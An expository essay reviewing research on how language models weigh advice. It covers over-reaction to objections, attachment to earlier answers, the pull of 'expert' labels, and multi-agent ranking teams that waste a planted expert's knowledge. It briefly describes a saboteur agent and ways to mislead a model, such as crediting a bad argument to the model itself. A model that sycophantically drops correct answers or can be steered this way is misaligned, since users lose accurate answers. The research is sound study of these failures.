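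When the first answer was hidden, Gemma gave way to opposing advice far too easily. Under Bayes' rule, it should switch only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An advisor with 60% accuracy should therefore persuade Gemma only when it is less than 60% confident, but Gemma switched more than half the time until its confidence reached 92%. For an advisor with 70% accuracy, this threshold was 96%. It was still 77% for an advisor with 50% accuracy, which the prompt described as random chance, so random advice often made Gemma drop a fairly confident answer. Randomness in the model's word choice can't explain this, because an adjusted confidence of 77% corresponds to an unadjusted probability of about 98%, and the model would nearly always have repeated its answer if nothing else had changed.

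When the model could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far. In the earlier example, a judge is 80% confident and the source is right 70% of the time. After disagreement, the judge's confidence should fall to 63%, but a model that moved 2.58 times as far would fall to 37% and switch answers when it should have kept its first one. After agreement, it would rise to 91% instead of 90%.

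Part of this asymmetry could come from the percentage scale, because a model that is 80% confident can gain only 20 points but lose 80. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, have no such ceiling. On that scale, the model in the same example still reacts about 2.3 times too strongly to disagreement but only 1.1 times too strongly to agreement.

### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

The model therefore became too confident when shown its own answer and lost too much confidence when given an objection. These opposing errors occur together in an ordinary conversation, because the model's earlier answer remains visible when the user objects, and the effect the user notices depends on which error is larger.

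Kumaran and colleagues compared each model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

| Model | Blank advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 too high | 30 too low | 9 too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 too high | 34 too low | 1 too high |
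| GPT-4o | 14 too high | 31 too low | 25 too low |

Gemma 3 27B's two large errors happened to cancel out, which would make it look like an almost perfect judge of advice in the last column. In GPT-4o, the over-reaction outweighed the other error. It changed its answer under opposing advice 84% of the time when it could see its first answer and 88% when it could not. Seeing the first answer had a much larger effect on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which changed its answer 36% of the time with the first answer shown and 82% with it hidden.

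A small DeepSeek model didn't fit the pattern. It changed its answer more often when the advisor agreed with it (47%) than when the advisor disagreed (34%), which suggests that it couldn't use this kind of advice.

Starting a new conversation therefore removes a model's tendency to stick to its earlier answers, but not its tendency to overreact to objections. If the user's first message includes an objection, the model will probably be easier to sway than it was in the old conversation.

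Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's answers on four-choice general-knowledge questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, whether its answer was visible, and the advice it received. The statistical model also closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on school maths problems without being refitted.

### Why a visible answer holds the model back

Gemma still uses the question when it is shown its earlier answer, so its stubbornness isn't just a matter of copying that answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking it which of two two-digit numbers is even, a task it always got right. In some trials, they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. If Gemma were just copying, it would have kept wrong answers as often as right ones, but it changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and only 8.8% of the right ones.

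This rules out copying as the whole explanation, but the model still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a trivial task. Copying could play a larger part in the latitude questions, because they are harder and the model has less reason to reject what it is shown.

Another possibility is that models favour whatever is in the prompt over what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed the latitudes of 400 of them in the prompt, so that the facts, like the earlier answer, were in the prompt. The model still changed its answer about half as often when the earlier one was visible (17.2%, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden).

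In the most revealing test, the prompt credited the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. This suggests more than ordinary anchoring, since an anchor should work whoever supplied it. People in the label-swapping experiments by Trouche and colleagues also favoured whichever number they believed was their own. However, the Gemma prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have given Gemma another reason to discount its answer.

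Other studies also find that ownership affects models' judgements. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from research on human memory and evaluation, and found that models may favour their own initial choices when judging options. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that an argument can persuade a model more when the prompt presents it as the model's own earlier reasoning than when it is anonymous. Ownership can therefore make a model either more or less likely to change its answer, and someone could mislead a model by presenting a bad argument as its own.

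Seeing their earlier answer also seems to affect different models' internal activity differently. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied agents that switched to the majority's answer on questions with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where a river rises, for example, a model must first identify the country. The researchers read the models' internal activity and found that these agents still represented their original intermediate step, even with their earlier answer deleted. Deleting the answer weakened this trace in Qwen3.5-4B but strengthened it in a Llama model. A model may therefore change its written answer while keeping much of its original reasoning, and these readings alone can't show how often the reasoning changes too.

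### Why opposing advice moves models too far

Over-reaction could mean that a model gives the advice too much weight or that it gives its own view too little. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate the two with a formula that they tested in more than ten million trials on twelve models:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + pull of the suggestion

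The log-odds compare the suggested answer with an alternative. A model that followed Bayes' rule would have w equal to 1, because it would keep its full initial log-odds and add the evidence from the suggestion. Kawada and Kellis measured w between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems.

Suppose a model's initial odds against a suggested answer are 99 to 1, and the source is reliable enough that its suggestion should multiply the odds in favour by 9. Bayes' rule gives odds of 11 to 1 against, so the model should still reject the suggestion. If the model instead raises its initial odds to the power w, with w at 0.4, they shrink to about 6 to 1 against, and the same suggestion leaves the model slightly in favour.

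A low w can't explain why Gemma gave way to a coin-flip advisor, though. However much a model discounts its own view, the odds still favour its first answer, and a coin-flip advisor should not change them. Something must also pull the model towards an answer just because it appears in the prompt, much as random numbers pull people's estimates. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) isolates this effect by inserting six lines that assert an answer and changing only who, if anyone, appears to be speaking. It concludes that most of what looks like conformity to peers occurs even when no peer appears to be speaking.

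Models are also more likely to accept wrong advice when it matches a mistake they were already inclined to make. For example, if a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127, and the model already gives 137 some probability, the report can make it more likely to answer 137. Kawada and Kellis found that such errors reduced accuracy more steeply than random errors of the same frequency. An advisor trained on data similar to the model's is therefore riskier than one that makes random errors at the same rate.

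Asking a model to check a suggestion first doesn't necessarily stop it from adopting a bad one. In logic problems, models that had correctly judged a suggested answer invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when the prompt included it as they solved the problem. A model's ability to recognise a bad answer seems partly separate from its tendency to use it.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with exceptions, found a similar gap, but the models it tested changed their answers too little. For example, "birds fly" supports the conclusion that a particular bird can fly, until one learns that it is a penguin. GPT-5-mini recognised that new information weakened a conclusion in 95.4% of such cases, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still followed in only 20.3%. Extended reasoning reduced this bias in the Qwen model tested with it.

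Models may move too far after advice and too little after an exception partly because advice supplies a replacement answer, whereas an exception only undermines the old one. This can't fully explain their revisions, because *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models tend to change their answers when a piece of support is withdrawn, even if the remaining evidence still justifies the original answer. In some settings, any sign of a problem may be enough to prompt a change. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concludes more generally that models usually violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs within a prompt, but suggests that models with suitable tools may do better. When the accuracy of both parties is known, it would make sense to have the model calculate the update with a program instead of estimating it.

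### Experts, friends and other models

In the latitude experiment, the prompt stated how accurate the advisor was. Real advice more often comes with a description of its source, such as "my doctor said" or "another chatbot told me". In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj measured how much these descriptions matter. They added a sentence to yes-or-no questions, such as one saying that the user had asked nine domain experts and all had answered "no". Other versions credited the same answer to friends or to other language models. The group had one, three, five or nine members, and its answer was right half the time.

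The four models in the experiment were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows how often they gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had given it, and how often they were wrong with no advice.

| Type of question | Nine experts wrong | Nine other models wrong | No advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
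| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Labeling the advisers as experts raised the rate by 20 to 25 percentage points compared with labeling them as other models, while labeling them as friends changed it by no more than two points. The last column matters because a model that would have been wrong anyway still counts as having followed the wrong advice. On reading comprehension, advice from nine mistaken language models may have raised the error rate only about five points above its ordinary level.

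Following the experts may have been reasonable. The researchers knew that the advice was worthless on average, but the models saw each question separately and had no way to find out. If nine independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous answer should multiply the odds in its favour by about 2,000. A judge who believed the label would then follow the panel on nearly every question where it couldn't check the answer. It could check the answers on reading comprehension, because the passage was in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows how much a label influences a model's answers, but not that the models over-agreed.

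Llama 3.3 70B's output probabilities roughly show how much each label influenced its answers. When the group was wrong, nine advisers labelled as experts typically multiplied the odds Llama gave their answer by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine labelled as other models and 10 for nine labelled as friends. If Llama were combining independent opinions by Bayes' rule, it would be treating each expert as right about 71% of the time, each model 60% and each friend 56%. These values are rough because a model's unadjusted probabilities are often too extreme, but experts clearly had the most influence.

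Bajaj and Tiganj also gave the models two contradictory answers, one from a human and one from another language model. The models changed only 4% to 13% of the answers they had given without advice. When the human was described as an expert, 91% of the changes on reading comprehension went in the human's direction, as did 95% on multi-step reasoning and 81% on moral questions. When the human was described as a friend, only 28% to 40% did. The models therefore favoured the human's answer because the human was called an expert, not because they favoured people over machines in general.

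### Saying one thing and betting on another

An advisor's label should matter less once the judge has seen how the advisor performs. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared what models say about human experts and algorithms with what they choose when they can see both track records. The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in mid-2024.

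Researchers measured stated trust by asking the models to rate a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by margins ranging from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B. The gap narrowed when the algorithm was called an "expert algorithm" and widened when it was called an "LLM agent". The wider gap is consistent with the experiments by Bajaj and Tiganj, in which other models' answers had a weak influence.

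The researchers then showed each model ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. In half of the trials, the algorithm had been right 90% of the time and the expert 50%, and in the other half these records were swapped. A model that always bet on the more accurate predictor would have picked the algorithm half the time. For predictions about students' performance and reoffending, the models picked the algorithm about 70% of the time. For heart disease, they picked it 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, with no clear choice in the rest.

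The researchers estimated that when the human was the stronger predictor, the smaller model in each family still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger models. The preference for the algorithm disappeared when the prompt described both predictors as algorithms, so it came from the labels.

Many models bet on algorithms with worse records than the experts, which conflicts with trusting experts more in general. There would have been no conflict if the algorithms had had better records. A model's stated trust was therefore a poor guide to whose predictions it would use.

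That finding is already out of date. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. The average gap in stated trust had nearly disappeared, and all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. Their bets also improved greatly. When the human had the stronger record, the estimated chance that a smaller model would bet correctly rose from about 31% to 93%. A slight preference for algorithms may remain, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Models now favoured algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets, the reverse of the earlier mismatch.

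### Models released in 2026

The same caution applies to the other experiments. Kumaran and colleagues used models released by early 2025, and the models that Bajaj and Tiganj tested have successors. If the pattern of trust in experts and algorithms could reverse in 18 months, the figure of 2.58 may not apply to current models either.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) report the closest replication on newer models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on difficult multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They then added a claim supporting the wrong option that a different model found most plausible. They varied the source of the claim but didn't hide the models' earlier answers, so the test of whether models are attached to those answers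 still has no direct counterpart on newer models.

Models are still sensitive to the source of a claim. They adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt credited it to a professor, a textbook or several independent sources than when it credited an unnamed acquaintance. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. The same patterns appeared when a model answered first and the user asked "Are you sure?" before presenting the claim.

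Answers that appeared to come from a lookup tool influenced models particularly strongly. Kawada and Kellis found something similar in arithmetic, where models gave their own answers more weight when a user stated a value than when a tool returned the same value. A faulty tool may therefore mislead a model more easily than a mistaken user does.

How much models revised their answers varied widely, even between models from the same company. In a comparison that also included questions the models had first got wrong, Sonnet 5 adopted the answer in 98% of cases when the source was described as trustworthy, and Opus 5 did so in 27%. Both adopted a user's unsupported opinion somewhat less often.

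Accuracy can't show whether Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 handled the advice better. Shapira and colleagues gave each model wrong suggestions on questions it had answered correctly, and right suggestions on an equal number it had answered incorrectly. A model would therefore end up right half the time whether it always followed the advice or never did. Given the information the models had, Sonnet 5's deference to advice attributed to a textbook or an expert is easier to defend than Opus 5's resistance, because real textbooks and experts are usually right. Opus 5 would be safer where such attributions are often false, for example when a model reads web pages that anyone can edit.

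## Group ranking tasks and the use of expertise

Most of the experiments described so far concern one judge answering one question. In survival exercises, a group instead ranks a list of items, so researchers can see whether the group uses what its best-informed member knows. Psychologists designed these exercises for groups of people, and researchers now also run them with teams of language models and with mixed groups of people and AI.

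### How the survival exercises work

In the moon exercise, a crew has crash-landed about 200 miles from its mother ship and must rank 15 undamaged items by how much each would help the crew reach the ship. The Association for Psychological Science's *NASA Exercise*, a guide for teachers, describes the usual procedure. Each person first ranks the items alone for about ten minutes. The group then has 15 minutes to agree on a single list, and every member must accept an item's position before it goes on the list.

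The teacher scores each ranking by adding up how many places each item is from its position in an expert key. This total is the Spearman footrule distance, and a lower score is better. The moon key, from Hall and Watson (1970), ranks oxygen first, water second and a star map third. A magnetic compass comes 14th and a box of matches last, since neither works on the moon. With 15 items, the highest possible score is 112, and a random order would score about 75 on average.

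In Lost at Sea, a group ranks 15 items after an imagined fire on a yacht, and the answer key comes from the US Coast Guard. In the winter survival exercise, the group imagines that it has crashed somewhere remote where the temperature is far below freezing.

The answer keys are less reliable than the scoring implies. One reader of the moon exercise objects that the stars would be too faint to see in lunar daylight, which would make the star map useless. The same reader estimates that all the items together would weigh only about 50 pounds in the moon's gravity, so the crew could carry everything and wouldn't need to choose. Someone who ranks the map low for a good reason loses as many points as someone who does so out of ignorance. The scoring also gives every position equal importance, so a person loses two points for swapping oxygen and water, the same as for swapping the compass and the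 matches.

These doubts matter less when researchers give one member the experts' own reasoning and ask whether the group uses it, because the answer key then only has to match the information that member received.

### What compromise does to a ranking

Suppose a user and an AI each rank five items, and the correct order is ABCDE.

| Ranking | Order | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | CABED | 6 |
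| AI | ABCED | 2 |
| Average of the two | ACBED | 4 |

Averaging the rankings means sorting the items by the mean of their two positions. A is second on one list and first on the other, so its mean is 1.5. The means for C, B, E and D are 2, 2.5, 4 and 5. The resulting compromise is better than the user's ranking but worse than the AI's, so the pair would have done better to adopt the AI's list.

Giving the AI more weight helps only past a certain point, because items can only move by whole places. If the AI's positions count for less than a third of the average, the result is still the user's list. With a weight between one third and two thirds, the result is ACBED, and above two thirds it is the AI's list. No weight can correct the order of D and E, because the user and the AI both have it wrong. Their agreement might even make them more confident in that order.

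Averaging works much better when the mistakes are in opposite directions. If one party ranks the items CABDE and the other ABDEC, each has an error of 4, because one puts C too high and the other puts it too low. Averaging the two rankings gives ABCDE, the correct order. As with numerical estimates, whether a group should compromise therefore depends on how accurate its members are and whether they make the same mistakes.

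### When human groups match their best member

A group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best member. The teaching guide's test is slightly stricter than strong synergy. It subtracts the group's error from the lowest individual error, so a positive score means the group did better than every member.

Weak synergy is a low bar because a group can often reach it by averaging its members' rankings, without any discussion. The averaged positions can't be further from the key in total than the members' rankings are on average, though turning the averages back into a ranking can add a little error. A group that only matches the pooled answer has gained nothing from talking, so *The environment matters*, a comparison of individuals and pairs, lists statistically pooled answers as a baseline alongside the average and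 the best member.

Hall and Watson found that groups ranked the moon items better after receiving instructions on how to reach consensus. In studies with 400 people, Bottger found that members' influence on the group's ranking depended mainly on their expertise, but that their perceived influence depended mainly on how much they took part. In *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, Bottger and Yetton tested individual training on the task with 376 managers and MBA students in 80 groups. The training improved both individuals' ability and their group's performance, and gave the groups better knowledge to work with.

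*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that human groups usually achieve only weak synergy when they don't know who the expert is, but perform at about the expert's level once they do. It cites Yetton and Bottger (1982, 1983) and Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002). It also helps if a member who is right can prove it to the others. This is easy with an equation but harder with a ranking of survival items, because nobody can prove that rope belongs in sixth place.

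Groups of people often fail to recognise their best member. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, had 748 people discuss Lost at Sea in groups of four and elect a leader, whose score on the task determined the group's reward. When members could see each other's names and genders, the elected leader scored 14.5% below the best member on average. Groups elected men 65% of the time, even though each group was half men and men did no better on the task. Giving members animal pseudonyms reduced the problem, mainly because groups less often rejected the best member when that person stood for election, but some good candidates still didn't stand.

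The researchers also simulated these elections with language models, which took on the participants' profiles and read the human discussions. Groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents elected leaders who scored only about 2% below the best agent. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because these groups could choose a top scorer much more easily than the human groups could. At least one man and one non-man tied for the best score in 93% of the Haiku groups, compared with 36% of the human groups.

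### Teams of models with a planted expert

Pappu and colleagues separated the problem of finding an expert from that of using one. They put four language models in a team and asked each for its own ranking. The models then shared their rankings, discussed them for four rounds in random speaking order, and gave their final answers separately. The majority's choice became the team's answer.

To create an expert, the researchers gave one model the experts' explanations of how useful each survival item was. In other teams, they divided this information equally among the four members. They then either told the team who had the information or left the team to find out.

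In another task, teams ranked four candidates for student body president. The information shared by all members pointed to the wrong ranking, and a team could find the right one only by combining it with hidden information. Either one member had all of the hidden information, or each member had the hidden information about one candidate.

The table shows the average errors. "Expert alone" is a single model with all the information, answering without a team.

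| Task and location of expertise | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, one member | 15 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Moon, divided | 16 | 30.1 | 29.4 |
| Lost at Sea, one member | 20–21 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Lost at Sea, divided | 21 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Student president, one member | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Student president, divided | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

When teams had a single, named expert, their error exceeded the expert's by 81.8% on the moon task, 58.6% on Lost at Sea and 73.5% in the student election. These percentages differ somewhat from those calculated from the averages in the table (about 72% for the moon task, for example), probably because the researchers calculated a percentage for each team and then averaged them. Teams still did at least as well as their average member, so they achieved weak but not strong synergy.

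Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival tasks, so the main problem there was using the expert's knowledge. In the student election, naming the expert cut the error from 6.1 to 4.6, so finding the expert was also a large part of the problem. A random ranking of the four candidates would have an average error of 5, so teams that didn't know who the expert was did worse than chance. This was possible because the shared information was misleading.

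In the rows with divided expertise, teams faced a harder test than strong synergy, because no member had all of the lone expert's information. A team could do worse than the expert and still beat all its own members. One of these rows also had the smallest gap. When members of the student election teams knew who had information about which candidate, their error was 17.3% higher than the lone expert's. The standard error was 17.7 percentage points, so these teams may have matched the expert.

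Discussion itself might have added errors, however good the members were. To test this, Pappu and colleagues gave all four members the full information. These teams had an average error of 16.2 on the moon task, 19.1 on Lost at Sea and 1.8 in the student election, close to or slightly better than the lone expert. There were only nine such teams per task, but the result suggests that the problem comes from mixing informed and uninformed members.

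### Why the teams lost the expert's knowledge

The teams' prompt included instructions to adopt the expert's complete ranking as a baseline, change it only for a clear reason and avoid "compromising or averaging". In one conversation about the moon task, an expert refused to move the portable heating unit up the list because the crew was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled temperature. Another member praised these points but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. The heating unit is 13th in the answer key, so this compromise alone would add five points of error.

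Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in about 30 conversations per task, all with a named expert. The labels draw on the philosophical distinction between replacing one's own judgement with an expert's and weighing the two. Two people checked a sample of 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. The table shows the correlation between the number of times each behaviour occurred and the team's extra error. A positive number means that teams with more of the behaviour tended to fall further short of the expert.

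| Behaviour | Moon | Lost at Sea | Student president |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Others propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds firm | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

None of the Lost at Sea correlations was statistically significant, and neither was the one for holding firm on the moon task. The other moon task correlations fit the idea that compromise wastes expertise but don't prove it, because teams that disagreed more at the start would have had more to compromise about and more to lose. But those teams also had more chances to defer, and deference was associated with smaller losses.

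Deferring to the expert on every item isn't always right either. The planted expert in Lost at Sea had an average error of 20 or more, so the other members could still improve on its ranking. In one conversation, another member persuaded the expert to move a transistor radio from fourth to sixth place. The usual Lost at Sea key puts the radio 12th, so the change improved the ranking. This may help explain why flexibility did less harm in that task.

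An automated search for better instructions produced a prompt that described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy. This prompt reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert's own error of 13.6. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the discussion itself and not the wording of the prompt. The wording clearly matters, although a team that copies its expert has no reason to hold a discussion.

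The voting rule may also have contributed. An expert in a team of four has only one vote, however much the others should trust it. The researchers chose this rule so that no member would have a built-in advantage, but someone who knew which model had the best information would probably use that model's answer without a vote.

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and found that larger teams fell further short of the expert. Team size correlated with extra error at 0.32 to 0.59 across the three tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. This is what one would expect if members simply averaged their rankings, since the expert's share of the average would fall from a half to an eighth.

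The same averaging can protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to make the team do badly, while no other member had special information. The teams did only slightly worse than usual on both survival tasks. Suppose three members rank five items ABCDE and a saboteur ranks them EDCBA. The average positions are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, so the team still produces ABCDE. But the majority can override an expert in the same way. If three members share the mistaken ranking CABDE and an expert ranks the items ABCDE, averaging still produces CABDE.

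This explanation is plausible but untested. The models' training included some information about survival, so they may have detected that the saboteur's ranking was absurd. A saboteur who moved two or three items by a few places and gave good-sounding reasons would be a harder test. The experiment also had only three runs per condition.

Pappu and colleagues ran the ranking tasks on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small models from 2024 chosen to keep costs down. These error rates may not apply to current models, since models' treatment of experts and algorithms changed a lot between 2024 and 2026 in the tests by Bo and colleagues.

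### Newer models on questions with one right answer

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks, and most of these teams included newer models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from experts) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The expert could change from question to question, because a weaker model sometimes answered correctly when a stronger one didn't.

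The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the score a team would get if it chose the right answer whenever a member had it.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ideal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
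| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's headline result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. This compares teams that didn't know who the expert was with the ideal choice, a much higher standard than any single model. Those teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and were clearly worse only on MATH-500, where two of the four members scored below 40%.

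When the expert was named, teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks and fell only about 4% to 24% short of the ideal choice. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide whom to name, so this isn't a fair test of whether a team can outperform its best member. Someone using such a team on a new problem wouldn't have those answers.

Even when no expert was named, teams that discussed the questions scored higher than a simple vote on all five benchmarks, and twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam. A user with several models could therefore gain from letting them discuss a question, but asking only the best model would usually work about as well and cost much less.

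### AI members in human groups

Adding an AI to a group of people can improve their rankings. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into online groups of three, some of which included one or two AI members. A winter survival exercise was given to 303 of the people, while the rest discussed an ethical dilemma or a film plot. The researchers made each AI either supportive or contrarian and didn't tell participants that any member might be an AI. People identified an AI teammate only 31% of the time and mistook a human for an AI 28% of the time.

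Everyone ranked the survival items alone, chatted for ten minutes and then ranked them alone again. People who had talked with another person and one contrarian AI improved more than those in all-human groups (by 0.85 standard deviations), as did people who had talked with two supportive AIs (by 0.62). The other combinations showed no clear advantage. The AI's manner is probably not the whole explanation, because it is hard to see why one contrarian AI would help but two would not, or why supportive AIs would help only in pairs. The AIs may also have contributed good information about survival. The results don't include a separate score for the AIs' own rankings, so we can't tell whether people moved towards those rankings as much as they should have.

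Groups could produce better rankings even when the discussion was unpleasant. In groups of two people and an AI, a contrarian AI made people feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion in the experiment overall, while a supportive one improved the discussion. In a related analysis of 92 groups working on an analytical problem, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, found that the quality of people's reasoning predicted how much they learned, but the amount they said did not. An AI that makes a group talk more may therefore not improve its answers much.

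Another experiment supports this. In *tAIfa*, Almutairi, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave ten teams of three people AI feedback on their communication after each of three survival exercises. Eight other teams received no feedback. By the third exercise, the teams with feedback talked for 35% longer and took 32% more turns. They scored 57%, compared with 46% for the other teams, where a higher score means a ranking closer to the experts'. With so few teams, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The feedback was also only about the discussion, so it gave people no new knowledge about survival.

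None of these experiments put an expert in a mixed group and told people who it was, so they can't show whether people would use an AI expert's ranking better than the models used one another's. The earlier experiment that planted mistakes in a chatbot's moon and desert rankings comes closest to testing the opposite risk, that people copy an AI's errors.

### Mathematical models of ranking together

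In *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues calculate when an AI's influence could help a panel of people. Each person gives every possibility a degree of disbelief, with 0 for the most plausible. A doctor might give flu 0, a cold 1 and pneumonia 5, which shows both the order of the three and how much less likely pneumonia is. The panel can add up its members' numbers and choose the possibility with the lowest total.

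The mathematical guarantees use only each person's top choice. Everyone chooses privately before seeing the AI's top choice, then switches to it with the same probability, c. The panel picks the option with the most votes. Let d be the panel's initial lead, meaning how much more often people choose the right answer than a particular wrong one. The expected lead after people see the AI's choice is as follows:

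| AI's top choice | Lead over a particular wrong answer | With d = 0.3 and c = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | (1 − c) × d + c | 0.335 |
| That wrong answer | (1 − c) × d − c | 0.235 |
| Another wrong answer | (1 − c) × d | 0.285 |

With n people and an expected lead of m, the chance that the right answer fails to beat that wrong one is at most e^(−n × m² / 2). For 50 people, the three limits in the example are about 6%, 25% and 13%. If the AI is right 80% of the time and picks each of two wrong answers 10% of the time, the weighted average of these limits is 8.7%. Doubling this to cover both wrong answers gives 17.3%, so the panel is right at least 82.7% of the time. Without the AI, the same method gives a minimum of only 78.9%.

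Copying improves the guarantee only up to a point. In this example, the guarantee peaks at about 83% when each person has a 6% or 7% chance of copying the AI. When that chance is 15%, the guarantee falls to 78%, below the figure for people alone. Copying makes people's mistakes occur together, so a wrong AI can remove much of the panel's lead. Once c reaches d / (1 + d), or 23% here, a wrong AI could eliminate the lead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

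These percentages are minimums, and a panel with a higher minimum isn't necessarily more accurate. If people's errors in the example are split equally between the two wrong answers, the panel would be right about 99% of the time, with or without the AI. A large panel of independent people with a clear lead has little need for the AI's help.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the formula. In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues give an example with the same panel, an AI that is right only 20% of the time, and a 10% chance of copying. Their older formula guarantees 15.9%, while the newer one gives about 47% if the AI's errors are evenly split. The older formula is so conservative that its guarantee falls as copying increases, even when the AI is always right.

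The newer model still assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent of people's and that people copy the AI at random, whether or not they have good reason to. These assumptions rarely hold for people using chatbots. The model also ignores everything below first place. In the five-item example, it would count the user's CABED as wrong and the AI's ABCED as right, but miss their shared mistake about D and E.

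### Whether models have already seen the answers

The full answer key for the moon task is on a public web page, along with the instructions and the list of items, so language models may well have been trained on it. A model that remembers the key could help a human group without reasoning about survival, and the group's improvement would be weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem. Qian and colleagues note that their online participants could also have looked up the answers. They told the models not to rely on general knowledge, to discourage them from using memorised answers, but the instruction alone doesn't establish that the models obeyed.

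Memorisation probably doesn't explain the main results of Pappu and colleagues. Their planted experts still had average errors of about 15 on the moon task and 20 on Lost at Sea, so they weren't reproducing the answer keys. Teams also lost the expert's knowledge in the student election, where the prompt contained the information they needed. But the models did fairly well on the survival tasks without any expert information, which could reflect general knowledge, partial memory of the keys or both. Larger and newer models are more likely to have memorised the keys.

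Researchers could check whether a model is reasoning about the situation or reciting the answer key for the moon task by changing a fact that should change the ranking. A compass is nearly useless on the moon but valuable to a crew that has crashed in a desert on Earth. A model that reasons should move the compass up the list for the desert crew, while one that recites the key would leave it near the bottom.

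## When taking advice raises accuracy and when it spreads error

When a judge changes the answer to a yes/no question, the change either corrects an error or introduces one. Advice therefore raises accuracy only if it leads to more corrections than new errors. Whether it does depends on how accurate the judge was initially, how well the judge tells good advice from bad, and how often the advice is right.

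### The break-even condition

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the rate at which the judge changes wrong answers, and h the rate at which the judge changes right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Suppose a judge gets 90% of first answers right, then changes 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the judge corrects 20 of 100 wrong answers but makes 45 of 900 right answers wrong. Accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points, to 87.5%, even though the judge is four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

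Accuracy rises only when

b / h > a / (1 − a)

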